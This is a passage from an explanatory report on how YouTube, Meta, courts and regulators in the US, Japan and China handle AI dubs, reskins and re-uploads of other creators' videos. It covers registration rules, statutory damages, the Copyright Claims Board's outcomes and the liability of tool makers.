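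YouTube has confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told *The Guardian* that YouTube had closed one channel in Kapwing's report and removed others from its payment programmes, according to Net Influencer. Kapwing selected the channels because they used AI heavily, not because they copied anyone. The closures show that YouTube will act against very large channels, but they are poor evidence of how it treats reskins and dubs.

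Smaller closures and suspensions rarely make the news. AIR Media-Tech, a company that manages channels, says in its guide *YouTube Algorithm In 2026* (2026) that YouTube suspended payments in September to channels with long compilations of sleep music and prayers because the videos were almost interchangeable. AIR Media-Tech's staff didn't think the subject or the use of AI was the reason.

### The complaint of faceless creators

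Many people make "faceless" videos, in which they don't appear. They may explain history over maps and archive film, and some use a synthetic voice because they are shy, have a strong accent or want to stay anonymous. These creators complain that YouTube mistakes their work for mass production. A carefully researched channel with stock footage and an AI narrator can look a lot like one that publishes unedited AI scripts.

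YouTube judges whole channels. According to The Next Web, creators can lose the income from every video they have made because of a pattern in their last 30 uploads. Yelyzaveta Lovtsova, who leads moderation and support at AIR Media-Tech, says even fully original channels can lose their payments under the rule on mass-produced videos. Her company sells help with such problems, but her claim fits YouTube's wording of the rule, which applies whether or not a video uses other people's material.

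YouTube answers that its standards haven't changed and that it has only explained them better. Halprin has also made clear that the company wants to pay for good videos made with AI. The rules don't require creators to show their faces. Someone who reuses other people's material can either appear in the video or explain what they added. YouTube also expressly permits using AI to edit scripts and create backgrounds.

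This answers the claim that YouTube bans faceless videos, but it doesn't show that reviewers apply the rules accurately. YouTube hasn't published the share of suspensions for this reason that it later reverses, so nobody outside the company can tell how many honest creators it suspends. Until it does, faceless creators should keep drafts, research notes and project files to help prove that they wrote the script.

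### Do the rules reduce copying?

Meta says that views of original reels on Facebook, and the time people spent watching them, roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. In 2025, it also removed more than 20 million accounts that impersonated large creators, and reports of such impersonation fell by 33%.

None of these figures measures copying directly. Views of original reels could double while views of copies also doubled, if people watched more reels overall. Meta decides which videos count as original, and it might count a reskin as original if its software fails to recognise it. The impersonation figures cover accounts that pretend to be a well-known creator, whereas people who reskin videos usually invent a new persona.

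Meta already had rules against unoriginal content when reporters found the altered video of Riya Ulan and the copied comedy routines on Instagram. These cases show that a copier with the right tools can still reach an enormous audience, although a few striking failures are not enough to judge how many copies the rules prevented.

Withholding payment also works only on people who want the platform's money, and some copiers earn theirs elsewhere. Reducing a copy's reach should hurt them too, because they still need viewers. YouTube's October change to Shorts may therefore matter more than its payment rules, if its software can recognise an AI remake as a copy. YouTube hasn't published any results yet.

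Another change will make copying less attractive to newcomers. According to AIR Media-Tech, from 1 February 2027 a channel will need 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days to join the Partner Program, twice the current requirement. People who repeatedly open disposable channels will wait longer for their first payment. So will beginners who film everything themselves, and they can't reach the threshold faster by copying popular videos.

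## Lawsuits, damages and government enforcement

A platform can close a repurposer's channel or stop paying for its videos, but only a court or tribunal can order the repurposer to compensate the source creator. In a few countries, police and media regulators also act against remade videos.

### Registration before a lawsuit

The Great Fire video is an American work, so its creator can't sue over the Spanish dub until the Copyright Office has acted on an application to register the video. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that filing the application isn't enough. If the Office refuses registration, the creator can still sue after notifying the Office.

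Owners of foreign works can sue in the United States without registering. The TMCA, a legal blog, explains that the country dropped this requirement for foreign works, but not for domestic ones, when it joined the Berne Convention, so a creator in Paris could sue an American dubber straight away. But YouTube releases a video in most countries at once, and the statute counts some works published simultaneously in America and abroad as American. Judges have disagreed about how this applies to online releases, so a foreign creator who plans to sue is safer registering anyway.

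The date of registration also determines how much the creator can recover. Under section 412 of the U.S. copyright statute (Title 17 of the U.S. Code), an owner can get legal fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. This rule also covers foreign works.

Suppose the Great Fire video came out on 1 March and the dub on 10 April. A creator who registers the video in May can claim everything, but one who registers in July can claim only actual losses and the repurposer's profits. This is true even if the dub is still online in August, because courts treat the whole infringement as having begun in April.

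Congress added the three-month grace period for newsworthy or suddenly popular works, which people might copy almost as soon as they appear. But copiers look for videos with proven appeal, many of which are more than three months old. Lawyers also disagree about whether streaming a video counts as publishing it, and an unpublished work gets no grace period. Registering a successful video before anyone copies it is safest, and normally costs less than $100.

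### Finding an anonymous uploader

Section 512(h) lets a creator identify an uploader without suing first. The creator gives the clerk of a federal court a copy of the removal request, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that they will use the name only to protect their copyright. If the documents meet the requirements, the clerk signs the subpoena, and the platform has to disclose what it knows about the uploader's identity.

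Google may have very little information about the uploader. The owner of a channel that earns advertising money has given Google payment details, which can usually be traced to a real person. The owner of a channel that earns nothing may have left only an email address and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. To link that number to a customer, the creator needs the internet provider's records, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that section 512(h) doesn't cover companies that merely carry traffic. The creator therefore has to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a judge for permission to subpoena the provider. If the uploader used a service that hides their IP address, the creator may still be unable to identify them.

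Uploaders can also ask a judge to cancel the subpoena. A California judge cancelled one in 2022 for an anonymous Twitter user who had posted photographs in tweets mocking a wealthy investor. The posts appeared to be fair use, and the judge gave weight to the user's right to speak anonymously. The Spanish historian who criticises the Great Fire video could make the same argument, but someone who only translated it could not.

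### The sums in the statute

The copyright statute's chapter on lawsuits, *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* (U.S. Copyright Office), sets the range of damages for infringement. The U.S. Code sets separate ranges for circumvention and for tampering with credits.

| Violation | Usual range | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement | $750 to $30,000 per source work | Up to $150,000 if wilful; as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know |
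| Circumvention (section 1201) | $200 to $2,500 per act | Up to three times as much for some repeat violations |
| Removing or falsifying credits (section 1202) | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | Up to three times as much for some repeat violations |

The number of awards for infringement depends on how many works someone copied, not how many copies they made. A repurposer who dubs the Great Fire video into five languages faces one award, whereas dubbing five videos into Spanish can lead to five. Infringement is wilful if the person knew it was unlawful or recklessly ignored the risk. Continuing to upload dubs after a copyright strike is strong evidence of wilfulness.

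Section 1202 protects copyright management information, such as a title, the author's name or a watermark. It forbids intentionally removing this information, or distributing copies without it, by anyone who knows or should know that this will help or hide infringement. It also forbids knowingly adding false information to help or hide infringement. A dubber who crops out the creator's watermark and adds their own channel name may break both rules.

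A section 1202 claim over a restyled video is less certain. A tool that redraws every frame may drop the watermark as a side effect, and the repurposer can argue that they never meant to remove it. Some judges have also rejected section 1202 claims when the copy wasn't otherwise identical to the original, while others have found no such requirement in the statute. The creator has a stronger claim over a dub that keeps the footage but cuts the credits.

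### Twenty ripped and dubbed videos

Suppose someone rips twenty of a creator's videos from YouTube, dubs them and publishes them on a Spanish-language channel. The table is based on the assumptions that the dubs aren't fair use, that each rip is one act of circumvention and that the court treats YouTube's rolling cipher as an access control. The last point is still legally unsettled.

| Claim | All 20 registered in time | None registered in time |
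|---|---|---|
| Infringement | $15,000 to $600,000, or up to $3 million if wilful | Actual losses and profits only |
| Circumvention | $4,000 to $50,000 | $4,000 to $50,000 |
| Total | $19,000 to $3.05 million | $4,000 to $50,000, plus actual losses and profits |
| Total if the dubber also removed the credits from each video | $69,000 to $3.55 million | $54,000 to $550,000, plus actual losses and profits |

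Statutory damages for infringement range from $15,000 (20 × $750) to $3 million (20 × $150,000). Removing the credits adds $50,000 (20 × $2,500) to $500,000 (20 × $25,000). Neither those added damages nor the circumvention claim depends on registration. But if the cipher turns out to be only a copy control, the circumvention claim against the repurposer fails, and a creator who never registered could be left with no statutory damages.

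Without statutory damages, the creator has to prove what they lost or what the repurposer earned from the copying. Suppose the twenty dubs brought in $8,000 of advertising money. The creator needs to prove only that gross figure, and the repurposer must then prove any expenses or show that part of the money came from something other than the copied videos. The creator might also recover a lost licence fee, but the total could easily be less than a lawyer's bill. The court can't award legal fees on the infringement claim, though it can on the claims over circumvention and credits.

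Congress created this gap on purpose. The 1976 law stopped requiring registration for published works, but Congress still wanted a public record, so it decided to encourage owners to register "in some practical way". The rule suits film studios, which register routinely, but works badly for YouTubers, who often learn about it only after someone has copied them.

Awards near the top of the range are unusual, but even moderate awards add up when many works are involved. In 2019, a Los Angeles jury ordered VidAngel, which had decrypted DVDs, to pay $75,000 for each of 819 films and television episodes, plus $1,250 each for circumvention, for a total of about $62.4 million. VidAngel later settled for $9.9 million, so copyright owners may collect much less than a jury awards.

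### The Copyright Claims Board

Congress created the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that opened in 2022, for people who can't afford a federal lawsuit. The U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026) describes online proceedings in which claimants can represent themselves, fees total $100, and the board can award up to $30,000 per case. The board can't order anyone to stop infringing, but it can record a party's agreement to stop.

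The board is unusually generous to people who registered late. According to the U.S. Code, it can award statutory damages of up to $15,000 for a work registered in time and up to $7,500 for one registered late, with a total limit of $15,000 for late registrations. The creator of the twenty dubbed videos could seek $30,000 if they had registered in time and $15,000 if they hadn't. The board can't consider whether the infringement was wilful. Claimants, including owners of foreign works, must at least have applied for registration.

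Creators abroad can bring claims before the Copyright Claims Board, but nobody can bring one against a person who lives outside the United States, such as a dubber in Madrid. Film studios asked for the board to be allowed to hear such cases, but the Copyright Office rejected the idea because claimants already struggle to reach US residents. The board also can't hear claims over circumvention or missing credits. The Office advised against adding claims under section 1202, which covers missing credits, because courts have interpreted that section too rarely.

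The board's main weakness is that respondents can opt out. They have sixty days after receiving the claim to do so, and if they do, the case ends unless the creator goes to federal court. Perlmutter (2026), the head of the Copyright Office, told the Senate that about 30% of respondents opt out. The Office's own report puts the rate at 32% or 41%, depending on which cases are counted. One claimant whose opponent opted out complained to the Office that the process was unjust.

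Her complaint is understandable, but the board needs respondents' consent because its officers aren't federal judges and respondents have a right to a jury. Both supporters and critics of the board told the Office that making it compulsory would probably be unconstitutional. A repurposer who knows that the creator can't afford a federal case still has a reason to opt out.

More claims fail for other reasons. The table shows the main outcomes of the 1,920 claims counted up to March 2026 in the Copyright Claims Board's *Key Statistics* (2026).

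| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Dismissed after the board's first review | 787 |
| Dismissed because the claimant didn't prove delivery of the claim | 272 |
| Respondents opted out | 168 |
| Settled | 155 |
| Withdrawn, perhaps after a settlement | 154 |
| Decided after both sides took part | 25 |
| Decided by default | 22 |

Only 47 claims, or about 2.4%, had ended in a decision. The Copyright Office argues that this understates the board's value, because the possibility of a claim persuades some infringers to settle. That is plausible, but nobody can count the settlements made before a claim is filed. The law firm Bricker reports in *What Does the Report Card from the Copyright Claims Board Tell Us?* that the average proceeding takes 518 days, but a video may earn most of its money in its first month.

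Video creators have won damages before the Copyright Claims Board. Plagiarism Today's *Copyright Claims Board Awards It’s Highest Damages Ever* (2024) describes a creator who won $10,200 and $8,400 from two property companies that had allegedly uploaded his videos to YouTube. Neither company took part in the proceedings. Those were the board's two largest awards at the time, and the record was still only $11,000 by the end of 2025. The average award was about $3,600.

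Plagiarism Today's *CCB Awards $1,500 for Infringed PhD Thesis Interview* (2025) describes a researcher's claim over an interview from a doctoral thesis. She first named only YouTube, then added two individuals on the Copyright Claims Board's orders. YouTube opted out. She couldn't deliver the claim to one of the individuals, and the other never responded, so she won $1,500 by default. If a respondent ignores such an award, the winner has to ask a federal court to enforce it, although the respondent must then pay the cost of doing so.

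Some European creators have an easier route. England's small-claims track for intellectual property hears cases worth up to £10,000, and defendants have no comparable right to opt out. In Germany, creators often begin with a lawyer's warning letter, and if the letter is justified, the infringer normally has to reimburse its reasonable cost.

### Japan's fast-movie cases

In Japan, police have helped film companies act against "fast movies", which cut a feature film down to about ten minutes and usually add narration that gives away the plot. They are much like re-narrated videos that keep the original footage. In November 2021, the Sendai District Court convicted three people who had posted fast movies on YouTube. They received suspended prison sentences of up to two years and fines of up to 2 million yen.

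Thirteen companies then sued the same three people in Tokyo. *Copyright Infringement Ruling in an action for damages against fast movie uploaders* (2022), an announcement by CODA, the trade association that supported the case, reports that the court ordered two of them to pay 500 million yen, the full sum claimed. The third had disappeared. According to CODA's *Copyright Infringement Fast movie* (2023), the companies served him by public notice and won a judgment for the same amount in August 2023.

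The court based damages on the price of renting a film on YouTube, at least 400 yen. Keisen Associates' *“Fast Movie” Copyright Infringement Decision Has High Cost for Offenders* explains that the court took off 30% for the platform's share, leaving 280 yen, then reduced the figure to 200 yen per view because the videos used only part of each film. The videos covered 54 films and had about 10 million views, so the damage came to roughly 2 billion yen, of which the companies claimed a quarter.

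The Japan Times (2022) reports that the uploaders had earned at least 7 million yen from advertising, so the award was about 70 times that minimum. Most viewers of a free ten-minute recap probably wouldn't have paid to rent the film otherwise. But Japanese law lets a copyright owner claim what they should have received for the use, so the companies didn't have to prove ten million lost rentals.

This method would produce much lower damages for the Great Fire video, because the original is free to watch. A court might instead start from the advertising income per view or the price of a translation licence. The fast-movie award is therefore a good guide to damages for recapping films that people pay to see, but not for dubbing an ordinary YouTuber's videos.

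Japanese authorities have since pursued other kinds of retelling. In September 2023, the Sendai court convicted a man who had posted gameplay from the story-based video game *Steins;Gate*, including its ending, along with condensed anime episodes. He received a suspended two-year sentence and a fine of 1 million yen. In October 2024, police arrested three people over a website that retold films and anime in detailed text with pictures. None of these cases depended on AI, but they show that Japanese authorities see a full account of a plot as possible copyright infringement.

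### Campaigns and awards in China

Chinese regulators remove AI-altered videos in large numbers, but mostly for reasons other than copyright. In January 2026, the National Radio and Television Administration began a month-long campaign against what CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster, calls "AI mashup" videos. It focused on clips that distort adaptations of the four great classical novels, stories about history and the revolution, and portrayals of heroes. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026) reports that platforms removed more than 23,000 videos and penalised over 100 accounts during the campaign, and that the total reached nearly 29,000 by the end of March.

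The country's internet regulator followed with a four-month campaign against harmful AI content. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), its targets included disinformation, distorted classics and low-grade material that officials call "digital swill".

A reskin that turns a revolutionary hero into a comic rabbit is an obvious target for both campaigns, but a faithful Mandarin dub of the Great Fire video is not, even though the dub more clearly infringes copyright. Source creators also receive no money from the campaigns. The campaigns can help a television company whose dramas people have altered, but the removal figures don't show how many of the videos were unlicensed.

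China's National Copyright Administration and other agencies have run a separate annual copyright enforcement campaign, Jianwang (roughly "Sword Net"), since 2005, and they made short videos one of its priorities in 2021. Copying for profit can also be a crime if the infringer's illegal income reaches 30,000 yuan, so a re-uploader who earns that much can face a criminal investigation as well as a civil claim.

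In civil cases, a Chinese court that can't work out the rights holder's loss, the infringer's profit or a fair licence fee may award between 500 and 5 million yuan. Awards depend heavily on who is suing whom. The website that turned a drama episode into still frames had to pay 30,000 yuan, and the face-swap app in Shanghai only a few thousand. In 2022, a court in Xi'an ordered Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to pay Tencent more than 32 million yuan because Douyin's users kept posting clips of a Tencent drama series. Large rights holders therefore have good reason to sue the platform instead of each uploader.

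### AI dubs in court

As of early December 2026, no court anywhere is known to have given a final judgment on an AI dub or AI re-narration of a stranger's video. The closest decisions each cover only part of the practice. *Lehrman v. Lovo* concerns cloned voices, and *Cordova v. Huneault* concerns ripped footage without any AI remake. The Shanghai face-swap case did reach judgment on altered footage, but the defendant was an app company rather than a channel operator. The suits against ByteDance and other AI developers concern the companies' own scraping, so they won't settle whether a user may remake someone else's video.

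Older cases on translations and copied footage already cover a full dub, so the lack of judgments doesn't make it lawful. A repurposer with a weak defence has a strong incentive to delete the video before the dispute reaches a judge. New precedent is most likely to come from cases with less certain outcomes, such as a heavily redrawn reskin or a loose AI summary of a short film.

### Can the maker of the tool be liable?

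A creator who can't find the uploader may instead sue the company whose software made the dub. In the United States, the creator could argue that the company itself copied the video, because its servers produced the new version. The company's best defence is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), in which a cable operator let customers record programmes on the operator's computers. The Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. A dubbing site that automatically processes whatever file a user uploads is in much the same position as the cable operator.

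Since *Cox v. Sony*, it has also been harder to hold the company responsible for its users' infringement, because the company must have encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Its advertising can prove that it did. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the Supreme Court in 2005 because it had sought users who wanted free copies of music. The slogan "turn any viral video into your own" is much closer to what Grokster did than "translate your videos into thirty languages," which is safe.

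The creator has a stronger claim against the company if its tool accepts a pasted YouTube link. The company then fetches the video itself, so it may be copying directly. If its software bypasses the rolling cipher, it may also be supplying a circumvention service, which is unlawful whether the cipher controls access or only copying. *Cox* doesn't change that. A tool that accepts only uploaded files avoids this problem.

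Courts elsewhere have been readier to hold AI companies responsible. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple requests. In dubbing, though, the user supplies the protected material, not the model. In a closer case from China, users of an AI image site had uploaded pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman to train small add-on models, which other people could then use to draw him. In 2024, a Hangzhou court held the site liable for helping them because it profited from the models and should have noticed such a famous character. The court awarded 30,000 yuan. Under that reasoning, a dubbing company would be more exposed over a Disney film than over an unknown YouTuber's history video.

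Japan has also extended liability to technical service providers. *Don’t Aid pirates* (Ebata, 2026) reports that the Tokyo District Court held Cloudflare liable in November 2025 for aiding two manga piracy sites that used its delivery network. The sites offered more than 4,000 titles and drew over 300 million visits a month at their peak. Few dubbing tools aid piracy so clearly, but a company that ignores detailed complaints about a customer could face a similar argument.

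If a source creator sues the company behind an AI tool and the company has to pay, it might try to recover the money from the repurposer who used the tool. The terms of these tools usually make users promise that they own the rights in what they upload, and often require them to cover the company's losses if they don't.

### Why few creators sue

The first obstacle to suing is cost, which can easily reach hundreds of thousands of dollars for a federal copyright case that goes to trial. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, warned in 2011 that the expense had "effectively precluded many authors" from enforcing their rights. A lawyer may take a case for a share of the winnings if statutory damages and fees are available, but is unlikely to take one over an unregistered video that earned a copier a few hundred dollars.

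An uploader in another country is also harder to sue. An American court may have no power over them unless they have signed a counter notification or aimed the videos at American viewers. Even if the creator wins, a court in the uploader's country may refuse to enforce an award that goes far beyond the actual loss. The creator could sue there instead, but would need a local lawyer, and some countries allow only modest damages.

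Copiers can also replace a lost account quickly, and the person behind a dubbing channel may have opened three more by the time a creator identifies them. A court order can cover both existing and future uploads, but it has little effect on someone the court can't find. Most creators reasonably choose a free removal request over a year of litigation.

These obstacles make a lawsuit unlikely for most repurposers, but they protect some more than others. An anonymous network abroad is very hard to sue, while a person in Ohio who dubs videos under their own name, earns advertising income and owns a house is easy to sue, even if they have copied far less. Copying from a film studio is also riskier, because the studio has registered its work and already employs lawyers.

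Lawsuits could also become more common if someone found a way to bring them cheaply. Strike 3 Holdings, which owns adult films, sues thousands of people a year for sharing them online. It registers its films promptly, detects copies with software and reuses much the same complaint, and most of the cases end in a settlement or a dismissal. Nobody is known to do this for YouTubers' videos yet, but a company could try by registering the work of many creators and searching for AI dubs. A copier is exposed to possible claims for three years after each upload.
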